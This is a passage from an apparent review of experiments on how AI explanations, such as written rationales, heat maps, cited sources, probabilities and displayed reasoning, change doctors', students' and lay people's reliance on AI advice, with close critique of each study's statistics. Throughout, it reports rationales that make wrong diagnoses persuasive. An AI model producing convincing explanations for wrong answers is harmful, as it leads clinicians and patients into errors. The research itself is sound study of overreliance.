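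A regression using all the cases supports the researchers' view better. It adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right, and radiologists' odds of a right diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with step-by-step reasoning as with the bare diagnosis (P = 0.016). This makes it less likely that better advice explains the whole benefit. But the regression combines right and wrong advice in one estimate, so the benefit could come entirely from radiologists accepting more of the right advice.

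A better test would keep the diagnosis the same and vary only the explanation. Until researchers do this with radiologists, the experiment supports the claim that step-by-step advice led to better diagnoses, but not that it helped radiologists catch errors.

The harm from the list is easier to see. Its first diagnosis was wrong in seven cases, and radiologists followed it in most of them, although the right diagnosis was further down the list in three of the seven. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses seems complete, so doctors stop looking for others. This could explain why doctors miss a diagnosis that isn't on the list, but not why they choose the first option when the right one is below it. A list with reasons resembles good clinical practice, in which doctors consider several possible diagnoses, but radiologists rejected the fewest errors with this format.

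Radiologists in every group also did worse than GPT-4 alone.

### Explanations with probabilities

An experiment with medical students kept explanations and diagnosis formats separate. *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (Khanna, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports 3,855 diagnostic decisions by 257 students. The students were in their fourth to sixth year at a Chinese medical school, according to an earlier draft, *AI Transparency Paradox*. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible diagnoses, saw advice from GPT-4o, and then divided the points again. They earned more for giving a higher probability to the right diagnosis.

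Some students saw a single diagnosis, and others saw probabilities for several diagnoses, such as 60%, 30% and 10%. Within each format, half of the groups also received an explanation that named the symptoms and test results behind the advice. The table shows the average probability students gave the correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

| | Right advice, no explanation | Right advice, explanation | Wrong advice, no explanation | Wrong advice, explanation |
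|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 89.0% | 95.6% | 10.4% | 7.3% |
| Probabilities | 85.7% | 91.7% | 18.2% | 11.6% |

Across both formats, explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the advice was wrong. GPT-4o was right about 73% of the time, so explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall. If students responded the same way to a less accurate system, explanations would still raise average accuracy as long as the system was right more than about 44% of the time (4.9 ÷ 11.2).

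The harm was greatest for students who had been right at first. When they saw wrong advice, they put an average of 35.7% on the right diagnosis if the advice came without an explanation and 21.3% if it came with one. These students knew enough to resist the advice, but the explanation made them less likely to use that knowledge.

Explanations of wrong advice lowered the students' scores by 6.6 points when the advice gave probabilities and by 3.1 points when it gave a single diagnosis, although chance could account for the difference between these two effects. When the advice was wrong, the students still did slightly better with explained probabilities (11.6%) than with an unexplained single diagnosis (10.4%). The draft suggests that an explanation can turn an uncertain set of probabilities into a convincing story.

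Khanna and colleagues also suggest why AI explanations might mislead people more than human ones do. When people explain their answers, those who are right tend to give richer explanations, which helps listeners tell good advice from bad. AI explanations are about equally rich whether the advice is right or wrong.

The results were even less favourable in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and correct ones did not significantly improve it. Students have less knowledge than radiologists for checking an explanation, and in dermatology experiments by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), experienced primary care doctors resisted misleading explanations better than lay people did.

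### Do people notice when the reasons are wrong?

If written rationales work because people can check them, a rationale with mistakes should make people doubt the advice. Kayser and colleagues tested this with 85 doctors and medical students who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each assessed 80 images: 20 without an explanation, 20 with a heat map, 20 with a written rationale and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time. Three experienced radiologists had rated how much correct information each explanation contained.

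When the advice was wrong, people with only a written rationale were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than people with a heat map, and 7.3 points less accurate than people with both. The quality of the explanation also affected their decisions less than it affected those of people with heat maps. When the advice was right but the explanation was poor, people with a written rationale were 6.6 points more accurate than those with a heat map, because they accepted the advice anyway. Radiologists in the study by Spitzer and colleagues responded similarly to right diagnoses with faulty reasoning.

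Mostly correct rationales could be dangerous too. When such a rationale accompanied wrong advice, people were about 10 points more likely to agree with the AI than without an explanation. For example, a rationale can correctly describe a shadow on the lung but attribute it to the wrong disease. Someone who checks only whether the shadow is there will conclude that the rationale is right.

Participants nevertheless liked written rationales best and heat maps least. They estimated that the system with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with written rationales, although both used the same classifier. Accuracy over all the images did not differ significantly between the four conditions. The text generator was much simpler than current language models, which might make fewer factual mistakes but write more persuasively.

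### Displayed reasoning and deference

Some researchers worry that visible reasoning looks like thinking and so makes people defer to AI. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue that phrases such as "I initially assume" make a system appear to have a mind that can judge and decide, and that people defer to it if they also believe it knows more than they do. Lack and colleagues recommend discouraging people from asking models to give reasons for their outputs.

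This recommendation goes further than the evidence. Lack and colleagues did not run an experiment and acknowledge that visible reasoning does not necessarily increase deference. The results for experienced radiologists and medical students partly fit their account. Radiologists, who had less reason to think that GPT-4 knew more than they did, followed wrong diagnoses no more often when they saw step-by-step reasoning. The students adjusted their probability estimates as if the AI were more accurate than it was, and explanations increased this overestimate. But the two experiments differed in many other ways.

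Palod and colleagues tested visible reasoning directly with lay people. They recruited high school graduates online and showed them difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems with answers from DeepSeek-R1. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgment. Each group had about 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
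|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The paper concludes that displayed reasoning persuades people whether or not the answer is right, and that only arguments on both sides help them tell the difference. But in its results, people who saw the full reasoning accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their acceptance rate was 21 points higher for right answers than for wrong ones, about the same gap as with arguments for and against. The result for the one-sided argument fits the paper's conclusion better, because acceptance rose for both right and wrong answers. Each percentage is based on only about 100 judgments, so differences of less than roughly 14 points could easily be due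 to chance, including the apparent advantage of two-sided arguments on wrong answers.

People's opinion of the full reasoning was a poor guide to how accurately they judged the answers. Those who found it helpful accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly, while those who found it unhelpful accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. People may have found the reasoning helpful mainly because it convinced them.

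### When the rationale cites sources

A system can also cite medical texts, which should give a doctor evidence that doesn't depend on the model's account of itself. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions alone, then saw a language model's answer with passages from guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported the answer before making a final decision. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

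Physicians' responses to the advice varied widely with the ratings. When the physician was wrong and the system was right, the physician switched to the system's answer in 76.9% of cases if at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 34.0% if none did. When the physician was right and the system was wrong, the physician kept their own answer in only 8 of 23 cases if at least one passage seemed supportive, and in 23 of 25 if none did.

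A passage about the right disease or drug can seem supportive even if it lacks the fact that would settle the question. The physicians had the passages in front of them and had to judge each one, so failure to read them is an unlikely explanation. Chanda and colleagues conclude that citations can replace scrutiny instead of encouraging it.

However, the researchers did not assign supportive and unsupportive passages at random, and no group saw the answer without citations. Physicians rated the passages after seeing the system's answer, and those who already found a wrong answer plausible may have been more inclined to see support for it. The experiment therefore shows that physicians deferred more often when the passages seemed to support the system's answer. It does not show in how many of the 15 cases the citations caused a physician to abandon a right answer, or how the physicians would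 have judged the same passages without seeing the system's answer.

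## Does expertise protect against misleading explanations?

Many of the medical students who started with the right diagnosis gave it up after reading a rationale for a wrong one. Experienced doctors should be harder to mislead, because they know what a disease looks like and can compare the rationale with the patient. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave the same kinds of explanation to lay people, students and physicians, and concluded that experience protects against misleading explanations. But the physicians had a much harder task than the lay people, so the result is hard to interpret.

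### Two experiments in dermatology

In the first experiment, 623 lay people looked at photographs of skin and decided whether each showed a melanoma (a dangerous cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). They first had a short lesson on the warning signs of melanoma, such as asymmetry and an irregular border. Each person saw 12 images, chosen so that the system was right about ten and wrong about two.

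In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians, with an average of six years in practice, and 320 medical students looked at 12 photographs of skin diseases. For each, they typed their three most likely diagnoses into a text box that could autocomplete the names of 445 diseases. The system was right in about 9.5 of the 12 cases.

The researchers randomly assigned every participant to one of four formats:

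- the system's prediction with a confidence score
- a heat map
- three similar images with the predicted diagnosis
- a written rationale from GPT-4V, an early version of GPT-4 that could process images

As in the experiment by Kayser and colleagues, a separate classifier chose each diagnosis, and GPT-4V then wrote reasons for it, even when the diagnosis was wrong.

The figures here come from the December 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026. Its abstract, on Stanford University's *All Publications* page, gives the same numbers of lay people and physicians and the same main conclusions, but its claim about the order of advice and judgment is more cautious.

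### How lay people responded

The table shows how many percentage points lay people's accuracy changed when they saw the advice after judging an image alone.

| Format | System right | System wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Every kind of explanation moved lay people further towards the system's answer, and written rationales moved them furthest. Overall accuracy still rose because the system was right five times as often as it was wrong. Compared with the prediction alone, a written rationale raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the system was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when it was wrong. If people responded the same way to other systems, rationales would raise average accuracy whenever the system was right more than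 about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)), even though people would catch fewer of its errors.

Neither the extra gain nor the extra loss was statistically significant by itself, but the gap between them was (p = 0.032). With written rationales, lay people's results depended more on whether the system was right.

For example, the classifier mistook one abnormal mole for a melanoma, and its rationale was that one half of the mole did not match the other. Abnormal moles can be asymmetrical too, but a participant who had just learned that asymmetry is a warning sign could see some asymmetry in the photograph and take it as confirmation. Xu and colleagues found that the rationales rarely included invented signs, but often included signs that were only partly present or hard to see.

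Lay people also had trouble telling good rationales from poor ones. Three dermatologists had rated each explanation for correctness and informativeness. When the system was right but its explanation was poor, people shown written rationales gained roughly 11 points more than people shown heat maps and 9 points more than people shown similar images. When the system was wrong, confidence predicted accuracy less well among people shown written rationales than among people shown other formats.

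### Why the physicians had little to lose

Wrong advice changed the physicians' accuracy by at most about two points in any format, and never significantly. Written rationales helped them least. The share of cases in which their first-listed diagnosis was right rose by 17.7 points with a rationale and 25.8 points with the prediction alone, although this difference could be due to chance (−8.1 points, 95% confidence interval −20.7 to 4.4).

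In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe quotes the lead researcher, Orson Xu, who says that clinicians catch bad explanations because they already have a diagnosis in mind and check the system's output against their training. Lay people, he says, use the same explanations to form an opinion.

The physicians' results are weak evidence for this account, because their first-listed diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI. Wrong advice lowers accuracy only when it replaces a right answer, so the physicians' accuracy could fall by at most 11.5 points. The lay people's accuracy started at 69.7%, so it could fall much further.

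About half of the physicians judged each case before seeing the advice, and each of them saw about 2.5 wrong recommendations. If they were right on their own in 11.5% of those cases, a rough calculation gives only about 22 right answers that wrong advice could have overturned, or five or six for each format. That is too few to show that physicians resist misleading rationales, let alone that they resist them better than misleading heat maps.

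Accuracy also stays the same when a physician switches from one wrong diagnosis to the system's wrong diagnosis. This is overreliance, and it could matter to the patient if, for example, the second disease needs a more dangerous treatment. Since most of the physicians' first diagnoses were wrong, most of the influence of wrong advice would have left accuracy unchanged. To detect this influence, researchers would have to count how often physicians adopted the system's wrong diagnosis.

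Physicians didn't follow correct advice closely either. With AI, their first-listed diagnosis was right in about 33% of cases, compared with about 79% for the system, so they put the system's diagnosis first in at most about 42% of the cases where it was right. When any of their three diagnoses could count, their accuracy rose from 16.1% without AI to about 60% with it, so many of them seem to have listed the system's suggestion second or third. This is a cautious way to use advice, but people who are reluctant to accept any advice will also reject much of the wrong advice, even if they aren't good at recognising it.

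Written rationales did benefit physicians in one way, by making their confidence match their accuracy more closely. The correlation between the two was 0.49 with rationales and 0.08 without AI, and the advantage over other formats remained when the system was wrong. A closer match can help physicians recognize when they are likely to be wrong and ask a dermatologist.

Xu and colleagues also cite evidence that physicians' resistance to wrong predictions has limits. In an experiment by Groh and colleagues, primary care physicians used a system that was right only 47% of the time, and the gap between their accuracy on light skin and on dark skin widened. Xu and colleagues suggest that physicians may be more likely to accept wrong predictions as a system gets less accurate, especially in difficult cases.

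The sample is also slightly doubtful. The researchers recruited it partly through online platforms, and the regression tables for the physicians include an age group under 18, so at least one participant either entered the wrong age or was not a physician.

### What the comparison with students adds

Lay people and physicians did different tasks, so a difference between them could come from the task instead of their training. The medical students are a better comparison because they diagnosed the same kinds of cases as the physicians. They relied on the system more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Xu's department at Columbia (DBMI), says that the persuasive effect fades "sharply, though not completely" with clinical training.

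In their main statistical comparison, Xu and colleagues call participants deferential if they gave right answers only when the system was right. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (0.4 to 13.0). It was 7.3 points lower among people who said they knew more about skin disease than among those who said they knew less (2.2 to 12.4). Knowledge of the specific field therefore seems to matter at least as much as being a physician.

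But the measure does not distinguish following the system from not knowing the answer. If two or three of the 12 recommendations are wrong, a physician who ignores the system and is right 11.5% of the time has about a 74% chance of getting all of those cases wrong. That physician would then count as deferential after getting just one of the other cases right. Someone who knows more dermatology will more often be right where the system is wrong, and so will look less deferential even if they are just as easily persuaded when unsure.

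The same problem affects another finding. Deferential lay people had been less accurate on their own than the others (65.8% against 72.5%), and Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but part of the difference comes from how deferential people were defined. More accurate people are more likely to judge correctly at least one of the two cases the system got wrong, and so are less likely to be classed as deferential.

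The student comparison therefore makes it less likely that the task alone explains the physicians' results. It doesn't show whether physicians are better at recognizing a bad argument or just know more of the answers. Knowing the answer does protect professionals, but only in cases they could diagnose without help. A better comparison would use cases that both students and physicians had diagnosed correctly at first, then count how many in each group changed their minds after seeing a misleading rationale.

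### Seeing the advice before or after a first judgment

Xu and colleagues also varied when participants saw the advice. Half judged each image without advice, then saw the advice and decided again. The other half judged each image with the advice, then decided again with the advice hidden.

The order could plausibly matter because a doctor who reads "irregular border" before examining a photograph may look for one and interpret an ambiguous edge that way. A doctor who has already examined the photograph can compare the rationale with an independent impression. Psychologists call the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees "anchoring".

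The results weakly suggest that showing the advice first increases deference. Among physicians with written rationales, the share of deferential participants was 19.0 percentage points higher when the advice came first. Adjusting for differences between the groups reduced the estimate to 12.1 points, which was not significant (−4.4 to 28.6). Among physicians who saw only the prediction, the order made almost no difference. Among lay people, deference was 8.4 points higher on average when the advice came first, but the adjusted difference was not significant for any format.

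The preprint's abstract nevertheless states that seeing the advice first led to worse outcomes for both groups when the system was wrong. The published abstract says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", which fits the evidence better. The deference measure has the same weakness here as in the student comparison. Also, one group made its final decisions with the advice on the screen, while the other made them from memory.

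Final accuracy was about the same in both orders. The difference was 0.5 points among lay people and 2.0 points among physicians, and neither was significant. Asking for a judgment before showing the advice therefore did not measurably reduce accuracy, though in a clinic it would take the doctor's time.

### Correct advice and annotated X-rays

Explanations can also help less specialised doctors more when the advice is right. Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2023), in *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, tested this with 222 physicians, some of them radiologists and others in internal or emergency medicine. Each physician read eight chest X-rays, six of which were included in the analysis. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Some physicians also saw an explanation, which was a mark on the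 X-ray where the disease was visible. The researchers told some physicians that the advice came from AI and others that it came from a radiologist.

All of the advice was correct. The marks raised accuracy by 5.7 points among the internal and emergency physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among the radiologists (p = 0.120). Gaube and colleagues conclude that the less specialised physicians benefited considerably, but these results don't show that they benefited more than the radiologists. One group's result can easily be significant and the other's non-significant when the true effects are equal, and judging by the p-values, chance could easily produce the 2.3-point difference between the groups.

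Radiologists gained little from the marks on most images, but seemed to gain substantially on the most difficult X-ray. This suggests that the case may matter as much as the doctor's specialty. A mark adds nothing if radiologists can already see the disease, but it helps them as it helps other doctors when they can't. In those cases, they might also be misled by a mark in the wrong place, but the experiment didn't test this because it included no wrong advice.

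Unlike heat maps, the marks showed where the disease was, and experts had verified the advice.

### Explanations for melanoma specialists

Two experiments on melanoma used explanations that follow dermatologists' reasoning. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024), a model looked for recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge, and diagnosed melanoma if it found at least two. The explanation named the signs and outlined them on the image, so a clinician could check each one, as radiologists could when the cancer staging system showed its finding for each lesion.

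Clinicians worked alone in the first phase of the experiment, saw the model's diagnosis in the second, and also saw its explanation in the third. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the shares of melanomas and moles identified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis and to 73.2% with the explanation. The last 0.9-point increase could be chance (p = 0.34). But with the explanation, the clinicians' trust in the system rose by 17.5% and their confidence in their own diagnoses rose by 12.3%.

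Clinicians agreed with the model's wrong diagnoses 63.0% of the time without explanations and 67.9% with them. The 4.8-point increase was not significant (−1.2 to 10.9), but checkable explanations showed no sign of helping clinicians reject errors. Some of this agreement must come from clinicians who would have made the same mistake alone, but a group that agrees with about two thirds of a system's errors does not seem resistant to them.

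Clinicians with more experience in dermoscopy, the examination of skin through a magnifying instrument, tended to gain slightly more accuracy from the explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely practised dermoscopy did best with the diagnosis alone, and their accuracy fell the most when an explanation was added. A list of technical signs may help only people who can recognise those signs. However, the correlation combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong, so it does not show that experienced clinicians caught more errors.

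A later eye-tracking experiment, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, found a clearer benefit. The balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists was 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). Accuracy rose for 34 dermatologists, fell for 20 and stayed the same for 22. The earlier experiment's gain of 0.9 points was not significant, but it is close enough to this gain of 2.8 points that the true effect could be the same in both, perhaps about two points.

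### Could the difficulty of the task explain the conflict?

Xu and colleagues found that wrong advice barely reduced physicians' accuracy, while clinicians in the melanoma experiment often agreed with wrong advice. The tasks differed greatly in how often participants would have been right without advice, and therefore in how far wrong advice could lower their accuracy.

| Participants | Task | Accuracy without AI | Change with an explanation when the advice was wrong |
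|---|---|---|---|
| Lay people (Xu and colleagues) | Melanoma or mole | 69.7% | 6.5 points more agreement with a written rationale |
| Clinicians (Chanda and colleagues) | Melanoma or mole | 66.2% (balanced) | 4.8 points more agreement |
| Primary care physicians (Xu and colleagues) | Name the skin disease | 11.5% | Not measurable from accuracy |

On a yes-or-no question, when advice is wrong, accuracy falls by as much as agreement with the advice rises, so the first two rows are comparable. Lay people and clinicians started at similar levels, and explanations of wrong advice shifted both groups in the same direction by similar amounts. Neither change was significant, and the clinicians judged different images, so the similarity may be a coincidence. But it fits the idea that explanations can mislead people who are unsure of the case, whatever their training.

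Misleading explanations may do the most measurable harm on moderately difficult cases, where a doctor would probably have been right without advice but could be misled. On very hard cases, wrong advice would do little visible damage because hardly anyone would have had the right answer anyway, and on easy ones professionals would be confident enough to ignore it. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues fits this pattern, because even its very experienced readers knew enough to be right but were unsure enough to follow wrong suggestions.

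General expertise may also be a poor guide to how certain someone is about a particular question. In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, ten lung cancer specialists and ten other physicians predicted whether treatment would control a patient's cancer. On their own, the specialists correctly identified 68% of the patients whose cancer the treatment would control, and the other physicians identified 77%. With advice and feature attributions, these shares rose to 83% and 90%, so the specialists changed their predictions about as much as the others did. No group received advice without explanations, so the explanations may have contributed nothing to the change. But the specialists showed no advantage in this task that could have protected them from bad advice.

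Case difficulty alone cannot explain how much people rely on the system, because the students in the dermatology experiment relied on it more than the physicians did on the same difficult cases. To separate the effects of difficulty and expertise, researchers would need to give easy, moderate and hard cases to people at several levels of training, with right and wrong advice at each level, and record whether they adopt the system's particular mistakes.

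Professionals outside medicine may be unsure more often, because many of their decisions have no later test result to confirm them. The practising auditors in Ye and Johnson's experiment could be persuaded by explanations despite their expertise, though the experiment did not measure how often this led them to make mistakes.

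## Why do explanations raise or lower reliance?

An explanation can mislead professionals who are unsure of a case, for different reasons. They may find it too much work to check, take it as a sign that the system is competent, or accept it because it matches what they already thought. Research points to six main causes, which can act together, but we would expect different results from each.

It helps to distinguish how readily people accept advice from how well they tell right advice from wrong. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, measured these separately in an online experiment with 290 participants. People who received recommendations performed as well as people whose system helped them examine hypotheses, but they settled for less evidence and so made a different mix of mistakes. Experts were as susceptible as novices. The experiment compared system designs,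 not explanations, but an explanation that only lowers the amount of evidence people need should likewise make them follow more advice, whether right or wrong.

### The effort of checking

People may accept advice because checking it takes too much work. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against the value of a right answer. If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task alone, many will do neither and follow the system. An explanation should therefore reduce overreliance most when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check.

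In five experiments, 731 lay people recruited online had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the suggested route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall, so people could discover the mistake by following it.

The highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, which were much harder to solve alone, but did not measurably change it in mazes of 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 squares. Written directions ("left, up, right, up...") described the same route but were harder to check, and people who saw them followed wrong suggestions about as often as people who saw no explanation. In another version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version followed a wrong suggestion.

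In the fourth experiment, participants followed fewer wrong suggestions when a right answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent. The larger bonus made checking more worthwhile but left the maze, the advice and the explanation unchanged, so this is good evidence that the effort of checking affects overreliance. If people overrelied only because the system looked competent, the bonus should have made little difference.

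However, the mazes were unusual because every wrong suggestion came with a visible mistake. A radiologist may study a heat map for longer and still find nothing in it that shows whether the diagnosis is right.

### Whether the user can confirm the answer

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. Suppose someone must decide whether a maze has a route through it. Finding one may require trying many dead ends, but anyone can quickly check a highlighted route. Fok and Weld compare this to NP-complete problems in computer science, whose solutions can be very hard to find but are easy to check. A check may be able to confirm an answer but not disprove it. If the highlighted route goes through a wall, the explanation is wrong, but another route might still exist.

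A cited passage can work in the same way. If a system gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and shows a sentence from a trusted source that says so, the user can confirm the answer without searching for it. Highlighted text does not always allow this. In another of Fok and Weld's examples, a system wrongly classifies a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. That praise may well have produced the classification, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A faithful explanation can therefore support a wrong answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider it more important that an explanation lets the user check the answer than that it is faithful.

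Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of these tasks, explanations clearly helped people and AI together outperform either alone, and these were the only five whose explanations Fok and Weld considered verifiable. In three others, the combination outperformed either alone even without explanations. The pattern is suggestive, but Fok and Weld classified studies whose results were already available, and someone who knows that an explanation worked may be more inclined to call it verifiable.

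They also propose a test that would be harder to reinterpret afterwards, in which people choose which of three exits has the shortest route. Highlighting a route to one exit should not help much, because a valid route need not be the shortest, but highlighting the shortest route to each exit should help, because people can compare them. The same problem arises in diagnosis, where a correct list of signs of pneumonia does not show that pneumonia fits the patient better than heart failure.

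Verification and effort overlap, since a busy doctor has little use for an answer that takes hours to confirm. They differ when an explanation contains nothing that could show whether the answer is right. More time or a larger reward might then encourage people to solve the problem themselves, but it would not help them find the error in the explanation.

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) tested retrieved passages and language model explanations as aids for checking AI answers against a document. Both made checking more efficient without reducing accuracy. Compared with the document alone, the passages lowered reliance on the AI, while the explanations raised it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) suggests that sources make an answer easier to check, while an explanation may only make it feel complete. Sources help only if they contain the deciding fact, and users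 need to notice when it is missing. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, dermatology physicians often abandoned correct answers when the cited passages seemed to support the system's wrong one.

### Signs of competence

An explanation can also influence people who don't check it. Giving reasons may make a system seem competent, so people trust its answer more. They may also feel that the system shares responsibility for the decision and take less care.

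Matschak and colleagues examined both possibilities in the online price experiment described earlier. Participants judged whether each of twelve cars was worth more than $15,000, and the researchers had manipulated the data so that the system was wrong half the time. A harmful switch occurred when someone abandoned a right judgment for the system's wrong one. The analysis estimated three paths from perceived transparency, meaning how well people felt they understood the system's reasoning, to harmful switches:

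| Path from perceived transparency | Estimated effect on harmful switches |
|---|---|
| Direct | −0.255 |
| Through trust in the system's competence | 0.796 × 0.265 = +0.211 |
| Through responsibility assigned to the system | 0.664 × 0.327 = +0.217 |
| Total | +0.173 |

The numbers are in standard deviations. For example, people who rated transparency one standard deviation higher rated the system's competence 0.796 standard deviations higher, and each standard deviation of competence went with 0.265 standard deviations more harmful switches. Multiplying these two numbers gives the size of the path through competence. The direct path reduces harmful switches and the other two increase them, so the effects partly cancel out. If the two harmful paths had been somewhat weaker, the total would have been zero, and a study that reported only the total would not have shown any of the three effects.

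This method, called mediation analysis, cannot show that the paths are causal here, because participants reported their attitudes in a survey after the task. People who had often followed the system might have justified their choices by rating it as competent. Or people who knew little about cars might have trusted the system more and switched more often.

The direct link between perceived transparency and fewer harmful switches is particularly uncertain (p = 0.045). People who found the system more transparent actually made slightly more harmful switches (a correlation of 0.139), and the link became negative only after adjusting for trust and views of responsibility. But transparency and trust were closely correlated (0.774), so few people found the system transparent without also trusting it. The explanations themselves had little measurable effect on harmful switches. The reported correlation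 of 0.105 equals about 0.3 more harmful switches per person over the twelve cars, which could easily be chance.

To test these paths, researchers would need to change trust or responsibility directly, for example by giving some participants a record of the system's past mistakes. They could also use empty explanations, which should raise reliance about as much as informative ones if explanations work mainly as signs of competence. The placebo explanation in the antidepressant experiment by Jacobs and colleagues did not clearly raise clinicians' reliance, although the results were too imprecise to rule out a modest increase.

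This cause also predicts that people will follow more advice, both right and wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, explanations raised the share of right advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not clearly change how they handled wrong advice, which matches only half of the prediction. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), a fact-checking experiment, participants who trusted the AI more also agreed with it more, while those who trusted it less used the underlying evidence more often.

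The wording of an explanation can also affect reliance. Cabitza (2027), in *How Explanation Framing Shapes Reliance on AI in Clinical Decision Support*, tested differently worded explanations with 52 obstetric nurses and 15 clinical scenarios. Compared with neutral explanations, those that stressed the risks of ignoring the advice greatly increased appropriate reliance but often also increased automation bias. Such wording may therefore help when the system is reliable but do harm when it is wrong.

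### Changed attention

A feature attribution singles out certain facts about a case, and people may then give those facts too much weight. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023) studied this in *Expl(AI)ned* with 607 lay people who decided whether to invest in a series of borrowers. An investment doubled if the borrower repaid it and was worth nothing otherwise. Participants saw ten traits for each borrower, including competitiveness, patience and agreeableness.

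Participants first made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model's prediction of whether the borrower would repay. About half also saw a feature attribution, with green bars for traits that counted towards repayment and red bars for traits that counted against it. The model's predictions were correct for 69.8% of the borrowers, according to the supplement, *Explainable AI and Information Processing*. Finally, participants judged the first ten borrowers again without help. They never found out whether their decisions were right, so they could not learn from the results.

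Participants who saw explanations gave more weight to competitiveness and patience, the traits that most influenced the model's predictions. They gave less weight to the model's overall prediction and to agreeableness, which they had at first considered the most important trait. They made the better investment decision 57.5% of the time, compared with 63.1% for people who saw only the prediction.

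The loss came mainly from decisions about very competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that such a borrower would repay, people with explanations refused to invest in 46.5% of cases, compared with 21.2% for people without them. Judging by the reported accuracy figures, almost all of these predictions were right, so almost every refusal was a mistake. The model had already taken competitiveness into account, but participants seem to have counted it against the borrower a second time.

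In this study, explanations caused underreliance. Loss of trust does not seem to be the reason, since participants estimated the model's accuracy at 71.8% with explanations and 70.6% without them. The effect continued in the final ten decisions, when nobody had help. People who had seen explanations were right 56.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for the others.

Eye tracking can show a change in attention more directly. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), participants who received explanations spent more time looking at them and less at the shift plan they had to decide on. They did not accept significantly more or less advice. The paper suggests that explanations replaced independent checking. This is plausible, but people may have spent less time looking at the plan without checking it less well.

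If explanations change reliance by directing attention, their effect should depend on where they point. Highlighting a laboratory value may help a doctor notice that it was entered wrongly, but make the doctor less likely to notice an unrecorded drug allergy. Researchers could test this by moving the highlight and changing nothing else. The apartment experiments by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues fit this account, because a note about unusual apartments essentially removed the clear model's disadvantage.

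### Too much information

Reading an explanation takes time and concentration that people could have spent on the case. If the explanation is too long or complicated, they may read only part of it, or give up and accept the system's answer. Unlike the other causes, overload implies that people will catch more errors if designers remove information, even correct and relevant information.

The evidence for overload is weaker than for effort or attention. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude from their breast cancer experiment that concise explanations can reduce mental effort and overly detailed ones can increase it. But the rounds came in a fixed order, so fatigue could also explain why the task felt harder. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested several kinds of support for decisions about diabetes. Text explanations significantly improved accuracy, while charts of past performance brought only a borderline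 improvement. The paper attributes the weaker result to the extra mental effort the charts required, but the charts may just have been less useful.

Word count is a poor measure of overload. In the experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists followed wrong advice far more often with lists of five diagnoses than with step-by-step explanations, although the lists were only slightly longer. The difference in length is unlikely to explain this gap, and how an explanation organises its information may matter more.

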